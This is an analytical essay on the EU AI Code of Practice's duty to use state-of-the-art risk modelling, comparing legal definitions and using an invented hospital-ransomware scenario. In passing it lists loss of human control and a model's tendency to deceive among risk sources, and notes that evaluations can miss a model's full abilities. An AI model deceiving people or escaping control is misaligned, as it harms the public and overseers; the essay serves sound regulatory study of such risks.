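# The duty to use state-of-the-art risk modelling in frontier AI regulation

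## What the law requires and of whom

Companies that make the most capable AI models and have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The promise is in Measure 3.3 of the Safety and Security chapter (below, "the Code") of the *Code of Practice* (2025). Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and six vice-chairs led the drafting of the chapter, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Code is part of the regime under the AI Act, a 2024 EU law that covers, among other things, general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Providers, the companies that place such models on the EU market, have extra duties if a model carries systemic risk, which the Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm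 from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact.

Measure 3.3 requires a company to work out how its AI model might cause such harm, using methods at the front of the field or ahead of it. The Code's glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a systemic risk might materialise, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Neither entry specifies a method. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, checks compliance in general, but the Code contains no procedure for deciding whether a particular method is state of the art, and no test for choosing between two methods whose authors both make that claim.

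The drafters gave less guidance on risk modelling than on the steps around it. Measure 3.3, which covers risk modelling, has three short points and no examples. For gathering background information, the drafters listed eight kinds of method, from web searches to expert panels. For model evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do, they gave examples and added an appendix on quality. The appendix has criteria for validity and reproducibility, indicative qualifications for the testers, and a remark that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. For risk estimation, they at least showed what an estimate might look like.

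### One risk through the whole sequence

Suppose a company is about to release a new AI model, and take a single harm: criminals using the model to attack hospitals' computers. (The case and its figures are invented.)

The company starts by identifying the risk, in this case a large-scale cyber-attack, which is one of four risks that every signatory with a covered model must examine. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. Under Measure 2.2, the company then writes risk scenarios, each describing one way the harm might happen. For example, a gang of five with modest skills might use the AI model to find a flaw in scheduling software that many hospitals share, break in, encrypt the patient records and demand a ransom. The number of scenarios and their level of detail depend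 on what is "appropriate".

The company gathers facts under Measures 3.1 and 3.2. It looks up past ransomware attacks on hospitals, asks security experts how such gangs work, and checks whether rival models already offer the same help. It also tests its own AI model, pushing it at least as hard as the gang could. Suppose the model breaks into realistic practice networks in 40 of 100 attempts.

Measure 3.3 requires the company to work out how a score of 40 could translate into harm to patients. For that harm to occur, the gang must choose a target, get in, spread through the network unnoticed and defeat the backups, and the hospital must then fail to cope. At each step the company works out how much the AI model improves the gang's chances. The score matters a great deal if finding the flaw was the only thing that held such gangs back, but less if good backups stop most attacks whatever tools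 the gang has. Under Measure 3.4 the company uses this pathway to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The Code allows words, numbers or a mixture, so the company may write "unlikely" and "high", or a 2–5% chance per year of €50–200 million in damage.

Under Measure 4.1, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It compares its findings with criteria it set beforehand in its Framework, the document describing how it manages systemic risk, and leaves a safety margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must hold the model back or add safeguards, and then go through the sequence again. It describes the results in a Model Report to the AI Office (Measure 7.3), normally by the time the model reaches the market. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, so the question of what counts as state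 of the art recurs.

Some of the wording late in this sequence limits how much the risk model must affect a company's decision. The tiers that the company uses to decide whether risk is acceptable must refer to the AI model's capabilities, and may also include risk estimates. A company could therefore decide mainly on the score of 40 out of 100 and keep the pathway analysis as supporting material. It must still take that analysis into account and justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

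The reporting rules also require more detail about model evaluations than about risk modelling. For model evaluations, the company must explain how it ran and scored the tests and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For risk modelling, it must provide "a description of the results" and anything else relevant to understanding them. Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep track of its reasons for choosing a method and give them to the AI Office on request, so officials may well have to ask why the company thought its method was state of the art.

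### From the AI Act to the Code

Measure 3.3 has less basis in the statute than one might expect. Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties. Point (a) requires them to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Point (b) requires them to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, but does not mention the state of the art. Points (c) and (d) concern serious incidents and cybersecurity. Risk modelling falls most naturally under (b), because it is part of assessing a risk. The Act thus applies the state-of-the-art standard to model evaluation, and the Code extends it to risk modelling, risk estimation and the Framework as a whole.

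A provider outside the Code might argue that legislators left the phrase out of (b) on purpose, so any sound method of assessing risk is enough. The Commission could reply that nobody can properly assess a fast-changing technology with outdated methods, and that the Code only makes explicit what (b) already implies. The wording seems to support the provider's reading, while the Act's purpose seems to support the Commission's. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

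The EU AI Act's *Article 56* connects the statute to the Code. It provides for the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, which should cover, among other things, the measures and procedures for assessing systemic risks, in proportion to those risks. The Commission then judges whether a code is adequate. Metaverse Law's *Overview* records that the Commission gave this Code a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025.

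Under the earlier text of Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the Union, which would have extended Measure 3.3 beyond the companies that chose it. The European Parliament and the Council removed this power in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises. The Commission can still lay down common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

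### What signing changes

Signing the Code simplifies a company's dealings with the regulator. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explained that it will focus on whether companies adhering to the Code keep to it, and that it may treat the commitments they have carried out as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. However, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company may withdraw its signature at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing.

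A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice. The Commission suggests doing this through a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that follows the suggestion has to compare its own risk modelling with the Code's "at least state-of-the-art" standard and explain any difference, even though that standard does not bind it.

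Both arrangements are provisional. Providers may rely on a code only until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European standard adopted by a standards body at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator starts by assuming that the provider has met its duties as far as the standard covers them. Complying with the Code brings no such presumption. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission may adopt common specifications instead. A harmonised standard could be the first text in this regime to name acceptable risk-modelling methods, or at least the properties they must have. It could also repeat "state of the art" without specifying either.

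### Who is covered, and since when

Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to belong to the most advanced class, and so to carry systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as carrying systemic risk. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model does not belong in the class.

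The drafters of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) estimated that about 33 models were over the threshold in July 2025. One provider can have several such models, so the two figures are closer than they look. But the drafters also warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise it or otherwise narrow the class of models covered.

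The list of signatories is a poor guide to this number because companies without such a model can also sign. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported some 26 signatories at the start of August 2025, and that Meta had declined to sign. By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28. In September 2026 its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. None of the eight companies that had dropped off since April was a leading developer. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta still has not signed. Measure 3.3 probably has no practical effect on most of the 21.

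The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, run its own evaluations, request measures as severe as recalling a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

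The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Why the standard moves

"State of the art" is a dynamic reference, a legal term whose content changes with practice or knowledge while the text stays the same. Legislators use such terms to avoid rules that are either too specific or too vague. According to Prović, a policy officer at the AI Office, very specific rules go out of date before anyone can apply them, and vague ones leave companies unsure what compliance requires. The AI Act uses broad wording to keep its rules from going out of date. Article 51, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, also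 requires the Commission to amend the training threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art".

The usual remedy for the second danger is a technical standard, but standards bodies can take years to produce one. The Code was meant to supply the detail sooner, and it was written in under a year. It is detailed in places, and its security appendix specifies 256-bit encryption for a model's parameters. On risk modelling, however, it repeats the broad phrase and leaves the detail to the next level down.

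There were reasons not to put a closed list of methods in the Code. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, but a review need not produce a new text, and signatories would only be invited to sign any new version. A list from July 2025 could therefore have remained unchanged until the middle of 2027 or longer while AI models changed completely. A closed list would also have given companies a reason to use only the methods on it, and the drafters wanted providers "to advance the state of the art".

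Without a list of qualifying methods, "state of the art" is hard to apply on a given day. A company that settles on a method in January and reads about a better one in March cannot tell from the text whether or when its duty has changed. A list would let the company check its own compliance and let the AI Office check it too.

It also matters that providers usually know the most about the methods in use. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because providers' own criteria still partly determine them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, similarly worry that providers' wide discretion and industry's role in writing standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

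Measure 3.3 looks especially exposed to this, because the drafters wrote little about method and companies must report little unless asked. The AI Office can, however, request the record of reasons under Measure 10.1 from every signatory with a covered model and compare the records, which no single provider can do.

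## What counts as risk modelling

A company needs to know which activities count as risk modelling before it can judge whether its method is state of the art. The Code and some researchers in the field define risk modelling differently.

### Two definitions

The glossary of the *Code of Practice* defines risk modelling only in terms of pathways. It does not mention probability or severity, which belong to risk estimation under Measure 3.4. The entry does not define "pathway", but the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) defined it as a series of connected events, conditions or factors that leads to the risk. That draft also put estimation in a separate measure, so the separation is probably deliberate.

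In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling more broadly, as two linked exercises. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard (the source of the risk) to a harm, and risk estimation gives each step an indicator of likelihood and severity. They argue that both are needed, because an estimate without scenarios gives an incomplete picture of the risk and "scenarios without estimation cannot support real decision-making trade-offs". They draw on Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 description of risk as a triplet of what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be, and a causal pathway alone covers little more than the first of these.

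*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-part definition, but Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray co-wrote both papers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the glossary. It describes modelling as the analysis of how risk sources, events and system properties combine to produce harm, and discusses the choice of risk measures separately. However, Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's rules on risk assessment. Because of these overlaps, the agreement on each side is weaker evidence of a consensus than agreement between independent sources would be.

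Suppose that, in the invented case of the gang that attacks hospitals, the company writes ten careful pages on the steps of the attack and on where the AI model would help, but does not indicate how likely any of this is. These pages count as risk modelling under the glossary, but as only half of it under the definition of Touzet and colleagues, because they leave out likelihood.

Measure 3.4 would still require the company to estimate the risk, so the Code's two measures together cover roughly what the broader definition covers. But the Code doesn't firmly link the two. Touzet and colleagues want the estimate to follow the scenario step by step. Under the Code, the company could write its ten pages and then ask a panel for a single judgement of the whole risk, such as "unlikely". Measure 3.4 requires the company to take its earlier analysis into account, but not to derive the estimate from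 that analysis. An official reading the result could not tell which step made the attack unlikely, or what new evidence would change the panel's judgement.

The words "state of the art" are a weak basis for treating estimation as part of risk modelling, because the Code gives glossary terms their glossary meaning and the state-of-the-art duty concerns how well a company carries out an activity, not what the activity is. One could argue that if leading researchers count estimation as part of risk modelling, a method without it is not at the forefront. That argument works better under Measure 3.4, where the researchers' preference for step-by-step estimates bears directly on which estimation methods are best.

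There is also a case for the narrower definition. Jackson and colleagues want more quantitative methods, but they point out that building a risk model is useful even before anyone adds numbers. It makes assumptions clear, reveals gaps in the evidence and identifies bottlenecks, the steps that hold attackers back most. A company can learn this about the hospital attack without knowing whether its yearly probability is 1% or 5%.

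### Neighbouring activities

A company might present documents from several other activities as risk modelling. The table compares these activities with risk modelling as the Code uses the term. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has committed to act, for example by adding safeguards.

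| Activity | What goes in | What comes out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling | Risk scenarios, background facts, test results | Pathways from the AI model to harm | How likely and how severe the harm is |
| Model evaluation | An AI model and a set of tests | Scores and records of behaviour | Who would use the ability, against whom, and with what damage |
| Risk estimation | Pathways, test results, incident data, expert judgement | A probability and a severity, in numbers or words | Whether the analysts missed a pathway |
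| Threat modelling (in cybersecurity) | The design of a computer system and an attacker's point of view | Ways to attack that system | Harm that the system does to others |
| Capability threshold | A test result and a cut-off | A trigger for safeguards or a pause | Why the cut-off is where it is, and how much risk remains below it |
| Safety case | A claim of safety and the evidence for it | An argument that the claim holds | Routes to harm that the argument does not cover |

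The distinction between risk modelling and model evaluation matters most in practice, because an evaluation score is often the only measurement a company has. Touzet and colleagues hold that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks themselves, so a capability score is an input to a risk model and never its output. Jackson and colleagues agree, and Ziosi and colleagues write that evaluation results alone cannot express risk.

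Their reasoning starts from the point that risk concerns harm, while a test measures what an AI model does under test conditions. Harm also depends on other people's decisions and the state of the world, so the same score is compatible with very different levels of risk. Some invented figures for the hospital case illustrate this. Suppose a gang without AI has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw, then a 50% chance of spreading unnoticed, then a 50% chance of defeating the backups. Its overall chance of success is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 2.5%. The AI model, which broke into 40 of 100 practice networks, raises the chance at the first step to 40% (assuming, generously, that the test result carries over to real hospitals) and the overall chance to 10%. If the hospitals had better backups, which the gang could defeat only 5% of the time, the overall chance would rise from 0.25% to 1%. The score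 is 40 and the gang's chances quadruple in both cases, but the added risk per attempt is 7.5 percentage points in the first and 0.75 in the second.

Even these figures leave out much of what an AI model can change. Jackson and colleagues note that AI can also let the same attackers attempt more attacks in a given time and enable attacks by people who previously lacked the skill. A model's success on practice networks is a poor guide to either effect.

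The Code supports this view. Its Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk, of which only 14 are capabilities. The rest include a model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, and facts about the world, such as the number of users and the balance between attack and defence. A company could object that the AI Act gives capabilities a special place among these sources, because it defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. But even under that definition, the risk is distinct from the capabilities it is specific to.

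A better reply is that a capability can be necessary for harm without being sufficient. If an AI model cannot help with any step of an attack, the company does not need to know much about gangs or backups. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, applied this reasoning to model evaluations. It would have let a company skip more elaborate tests if a simple but rigorous one showed beyond reasonable doubt that the model lacked the ability to cause a given level of risk. The final Code keeps a general version of the idea in its recitals. Low scores can be enough to rule out a given level of risk from the model, but only if the test brings out everything the model can do. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluators often give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than later users will have.

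Threat modelling is harder to separate from risk modelling, because people use the term in at least three ways. Ziosi and colleagues explain that in cybersecurity it means finding the threats to a computer system and their consequences for the people who depend on it. In AI safety, it sometimes means finding the threats that an AI system poses to society, which is close to the Code's risk modelling. Touzet and colleagues use it for the part of risk modelling that deals with an adversary who intends harm. The second draft of the Code treated "threat modelling" as another name for risk modelling. The final glossary still notes that many people use the terms interchangeably, but it uses "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a special meaning in cybersecurity.

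The choice of word has practical consequences. A security team that does threat modelling on its own company's servers will find ways someone could steal the AI model. This helps meet the Code's separate commitment on security, and theft may be one step on a pathway to harm, but the analysis stops before anyone outside the company is harmed. A company that looks only at adversaries will miss harm that nobody intends. Two of the Code's four mandatory risks include such harm, through accidents with dangerous materials and loss of control over the AI model.

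Safety cases resemble risk models because both break a large question into smaller parts. According to Touzet and colleagues, they differ in how the writer chooses those parts. A risk modeller starts from an event and traces the ways it could lead to harm, while the writer of a safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe and looks for the smallest set of evidence that would credibly support it. The writer of a safety case also considers "defeaters", conditions under which the argument would fail, so the safety case covers some routes to harm, but only those that bear on the argument.

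Touzet and colleagues add two criticisms. First, writers of safety cases often replace a claim they cannot test with a related one they can, such as replacing "criminals cannot use this model to attack hospitals" with "the model fails these practice attacks". The replacement may be sensible, but the document then no longer describes the real pathway to harm. Second, they cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that people who set out to prove safety tend to notice the evidence for it, and that a persuasive argument can hide failures nobody has examined. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit frontier AI when the risks are numerous and hard to define. These criticisms count against substituting a safety case for a risk model, but not against using both, and Touzet and colleagues recommend using the results of risk modelling as evidence in a safety case.

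A safety case fits naturally under Measure 7.2 of the Code, which requires the Model Report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These are close to the main claim and the defeaters of a safety case. Measure 7.3 separately requires the results of risk modelling, so a company that submits a good safety case has probably met Measure 7.2 but may still need to meet Measure 7.3.

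### Whether the duty requires numbers

Measure 3.4 accepts quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative estimates, and two of its three examples contain no numbers. On a plain reading, a company may write its estimates in words, and the narrower definition of risk modelling does not require any estimate.

The main legal argument for quantifying risk comes from Article 3(2) of the AI Act, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The Act's definitions prevail over the Code's where they conflict. According to Digi-Con's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, the drafters tied the Code's list of risks to severity and probability from the first draft on. The argument is that probability is a quantity, and that it is unclear how anyone can combine two verbal ratings. A 2% yearly chance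 of €100 million in damage gives an expected loss of €2 million a year, but "unlikely" and "high" don't give a definite level of risk until someone decides how to rank the combinations of words.

This argument does not show that every risk estimate must be a number. Touzet and colleagues quote almost the same definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide from which many international standards derive. Yet Ziosi and colleagues report that risk-management standards accept qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative measures, depending on the purpose. Safety professionals have thus worked with this kind of definition for years without concluding that it requires numbers. The definition does rule out an estimate that covers only probability or only severity.

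The practical case for numbers is stronger. According to Touzet and colleagues, numbers make it easier to compare risks and to find the steps where AI adds most. Analysts can also check them against later evidence, such as incident records, and state how confident they are in them. Jackson and colleagues add that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. Two companies could both write "unlikely" when one means a chance of 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 1,000, and the AI Office would have no way to tell.

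But numbers can also mislead. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a score may compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and Touzet and colleagues, who favour numbers, concede that people give figures too much weight when they look exact. For example, a 0.002% yearly chance of €100 billion in damage gives the same expected €2 million as the risk above, though a regulator concerned with large-scale harm would hardly treat the two alike. Some harms are also hard to measure. Ziosi and colleagues mention discrimination and human rights violations, which are difficult to estimate clearly, and loss of control, for which there are no relevant historical data.

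In other industries, serious risk modelling does not always use probabilities. In the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding, engineers map the pathways to catastrophic failure without assigning likelihoods to them, and must show by measurement and testing that the submarine withstands each scenario. Touzet and colleagues explain that the programme excludes probabilistic assessments from certification because nobody can verify them. Nuclear regulators also require a pass-or-fail analysis of certain severe accidents, such as a major break in a coolant pipe, alongside a probabilistic study of thousands of possible accidents.

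These precedents are of limited help to AI companies. Naval engineers can calculate whether a hull will hold at a given depth because they know how it was built and which physical laws apply. AI developers have no comparable account of how their models work, so they can rarely guarantee that a model will behave safely under conditions they have not tested. SUBSAFE relies on strong physical evidence instead of probabilities. A company that provides neither has only described how things might go wrong.

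On balance, the duty does not seem to require numbers for every risk. A company may express an estimate in words, but it must still use at least state-of-the-art methods to reach it. If a credible quantitative method exists for a risk, a company that writes "unlikely" for that risk may have to explain why it did not use the method. Such a method is more likely to exist for cyber-attacks than for loss of control, because analysts have at least some past attacks to work from. A company that uses words can avoid much of the vagueness by defining them, for example by stating that "unlikely" means a yearly chance between 1% and 5%.

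### Three documents

Suppose that a company submits one of three documents to the AI Office as its risk modelling for cyber-attacks.

One reports that the AI model broke into 40 of 100 practice networks, that the company's threshold is 60, and that the risk is therefore acceptable. This is a model evaluation with a decision rule. It meets neither definition, because it contains no pathway and no estimate of harm. If the company chose 60 by working out which step holds gangs back and how well an AI model would have to perform to remove that obstacle, then it has done some risk modelling and should submit that reasoning. The third draft of the Code would have pushed companies to do this, because it required model evaluations to inform risk indicators for particular risk scenarios. Measure 3.2 of the final Code does not repeat this requirement.

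Another document describes a scenario that Ziosi and colleagues offer as a simplified example of a cyber risk model. Moderately resourced groups attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, using AI to collect email addresses, write the malicious software and compose convincing messages. Because each step now takes less skill and time, attacks become more frequent and succeed more often, and the businesses lose more money. The scenario specifies a pathway, as the glossary requires, because it includes an attacker, a target, a sequence of steps and a harm, and indicates how AI changes the outcome. It does not meet the broader definition because it gives neither the likelihood nor the size of the losses.

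Passing the glossary test does not make the story adequate under Measure 3.3. Touzet and colleagues expect a well-formed scenario to identify the barriers that might stop the harm, and the story mentions no email filters or backups. Measure 3.3 also requires a company to build on the risk scenarios it has already written, so resubmitting one of them is not enough. The company would at least have to show how it arrived at these steps and whether it looked for others, since the glossary requires a "structured process" and "pathways" in the plural.

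The remaining document is a safety case, which mainly claims that the AI model gives criminals no significant help in attacking hospitals. The broader definition excludes it because it contains no estimate of likelihood, even in words. Whether it meets the glossary definition depends on the company's argument. If the company relies on the claim that its filters block almost all harmful requests, the document describes a safeguard but no pathway. If the company goes through particular attackers, methods and targets and shows at each point why the AI model would not help, the document contains pathways, and it would be pedantic to reject it because of its title.

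A cleverer safety case might rest on a single bottleneck, but the company would first have to map the routes of attack to show that they all pass through it. For example, the company could argue that every attack on a hospital requires a usable software flaw, that the AI model cannot find one, and that the company therefore need not examine the later steps. If this is right, it deals with many pathways at once. But a gang can also get in without a software flaw, by using a stolen password or tricking a member of staff.

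## How other laws define a technical standard that changes over time

Legislators used dynamic references such as "state of the art" long before they regulated AI, including in laws for nuclear plant operators, medical device makers and companies that hold personal data. These laws differ on three questions that Measure 3.3 leaves open: whether a method counts before most of the field has accepted it, whether a company may choose a cheaper method, and who decides when experts disagree.

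To see the differences, suppose companies can model the risk of attacks on hospitals in three ways. Most companies use a ratings table, in which staff mark each step of an attack as easy, moderate or hard. Two companies use a pathway calculation, which gives each step a probability and has matched real incidents well. A university group has just published a simulation of criminal gangs that matches past attacks even better, but it is expensive to run and no company has tried it.

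### Three levels in German law

The German Federal Constitutional Court compared such phrases in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The owner of a farm less than a mile from a planned fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, had sued to have the reactor's licence revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology. The Constitutional Court upheld the phrase and distinguished three levels of strictness in explaining why.

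The least strict standard is "generally recognized technical rules". An authority or a court only has to establish what most practitioners think, which is fairly easy to prove. German courts usually presume that published industrial standards reflect these rules, and a party that disagrees must produce evidence. The court recognized that majority opinion lags behind technology, which is a drawback of this standard. In the invented example, a company using the ratings table would comply until most of its peers had switched to a newer method.

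At the middle level, the "state of the art", a technique needs neither general recognition nor confirmation in practice. According to the full German text of the judgment, this moves the legal standard to the front of technical development, and authorities and courts must engage with the experts' disputes to determine what is technically necessary, suitable, appropriate and avoidable. The pathway calculation could therefore be the required method even though only two companies use it. Counting users would no longer prove anything, so both sides would need expert evidence on how well the methods work.

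It is harder to say whether the simulation meets this standard. Germany's main emissions law currently defines the state of the art as advanced processes whose practical suitability appears assured, and it requires authorities to keep the cost of a measure in proportion to its benefit. An expensive simulation that no company has tried might meet neither requirement.

The Atomic Energy Act sets the strictest level, the state of science and technology. The judgment explains that an applicant must take whatever precautions the latest scientific findings show to be necessary. If engineers can't yet build them, the authority must refuse the licence. At this level, a company could not ignore the simulation just because it was expensive or nobody else used it. If the simulation revealed a serious risk that no available safeguard could control, the company would have to hold back its AI model.

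Even this level doesn't require certainty. The German Federal Constitutional Court accepted some residual risk, provided that an accident was as unlikely as possible, and the more serious the potential harm, the less likely it had to be. BMUV's *Constitution and Laws*, the German environment ministry's overview of nuclear law, quotes the resulting test that harm must be "practically ruled out" according to the state of science and technology.

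The court's reason for tolerating vague terms applies well beyond reactors. It held that rigid rules "would impede rather than promote technical development" and so could make people less safe. It also acknowledged that authorities and courts must then supply the content that the legislature left out. But in its 2021 ruling on climate law, the German Federal Constitutional Court held that the argument from Kalkar did not excuse parliament from legislating where the task was to make further progress possible, rather than to keep up with progress already under way. One could say something similar about AI risk modelling, where the methods are immature.

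German case law after Kalkar left much of the task of judging technical disputes to the regulator, although Kalkar itself seems to require judges to take sides. According to *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a court filing by the anti-nuclear campaign group IPPNW, the Federal Administrative Court's 1985 ruling on a nuclear plant at Wyhl bars judges from replacing the regulator's assessment of a scientific dispute, or the resulting risk estimate, with their own.

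EU law has a similar doctrine. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) explains that regulators have some discretion when a decision needs a complex, evidence-based assessment that a court could not do better in hindsight. It cites *TU München* (1991), a case about customs duty on an electron microscope, which the Commission lost partly because the experts it had consulted lacked the necessary technical knowledge. If the AI Office rejected a company's risk-modelling method, the Court of Justice would probably check whether the officials had consulted people who understood risk modelling and given adequate reasons, rather than redo the technical comparison itself.

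### Accepted good practice in medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, gives "state of the art" a much more cautious meaning. It defines the term as the developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on "the relevant consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". A note adds that this means what is currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology and medicine, which is not necessarily the most advanced solution. Despite the name, this is close to the lowest of the Kalkar levels. The EU's Medical Device Regulation uses a clearer phrase, "generally acknowledged state of the art".

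ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of the harm they could cause, compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk, and reduce the risk where necessary. Estimates may be in words or numbers. If nobody can estimate a probability, the manufacturer lists the possible consequences instead. The standard does not prescribe a technique, although a companion guide describes several, including fault trees, which trace a failure back to combinations of smaller ones. The state of the art matters mainly when the manufacturer sets its criteria for acceptable risk, and again after sale, when it must check whether accepted practice has changed. ISO 14971 therefore defines "state of the art" but provides no precedent for using the term to choose a risk-modelling method.

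The definition does not mention cost. Cost did become a point of conflict with EU law, because an earlier edition of the standard discussed reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows for economic considerations. According to an annex to the 2012 European edition, the EU directives of the time required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, without taking economic considerations into account.

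A definition based on consolidated findings suits a field in which doctors and engineers have decades of experience with similar products. AI risk modelling has few findings to consolidate. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on either the state of the art or what best practices should involve. Under the ISO definition, the company with the ratings table could point out that most of its competitors use one too. An official could answer that a common practice is not a consolidated finding. If the official is right, there may not yet be any method that meets the ISO definition.

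### Data security and the price of protection

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations that process personal data to take security measures appropriate to the risk. The state of the art is one of several factors they must consider, along with "the costs of implementation", the circumstances of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The GDPR does not define "state of the art". In guidelines on another article that uses the same phrase, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, describes it as current progress in technology that is available on the market, and tells organisations to reassess it continuously.

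This makes the duty weaker than one to "use at least state-of-the-art" methods. A small clinic that knows of the best available protection for its records can lawfully choose something cheaper, as long as it is still appropriate to the risk. Measure 3.3 does not contain the words "costs of implementation", so a provider cannot rely on them. Under the Board's guidelines, an organisation need not spend a disproportionate amount if a cheaper measure is equally effective, but being unable to afford compliance does not excuse a breach.

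Article 32 of the GDPR says which harms a risk assessment must consider, such as accidental loss or unauthorised disclosure of data, but leaves the method of assessment open. It also requires organisations to test their security measures regularly where appropriate. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had stolen data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that the theft did not by itself show that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its measures were appropriate. National judges had to examine those measures in substance. An expert report was not always needed as proof, and was not always enough.

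A signatory to the Code that objects to the cost of a method would have to argue from proportionality, the EU principle that public measures must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Office, apply this principle to model evaluations. They consider an evaluation suitable if it gives enough information about the risk, necessary if no less burdensome evaluation would be at least as effective, and balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

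Three tests of whether an AI model can find and exploit unknown software flaws differ in cost and in how much their results show. HonestCyberEval is cheap, but it gives the model strong hints, so passing it shows little, though failing it is informative. BountyBench is more realistic and takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. A regulator might ask for the cheap test first and require the others only if there are signs of higher risk. The provider's size also matters, as does how far it created its own constraints.

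The same reasoning applies fairly well to risk modelling. If the AI Office could learn nearly as much about hospital attacks from the pathway calculation as from the simulation, requiring the simulation would be hard to justify. But someone would first have to measure how much each method reveals about the risk. Mougan and colleagues describe this measurement as an open problem even for model evaluations, which at least produce scores.

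### Knowledge that a producer could have found

In product liability cases, courts look back at what a company could have known. Under the EU's 1985 directive, a producer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. But Article 7(e) provides a "development-risk defence" if the producer proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it put the product into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

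The United Kingdom had written a softer version into its own law, which asked whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission sued, arguing that this excused companies that were no worse than their competitors. The Court of Justice dismissed the action in Case C-300/95 in 1997, because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the law in that way. The Court also said that the test is the state of objective knowledge, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", rather than industry practice. It does not matter whether the particular producer had any of that knowledge, but the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

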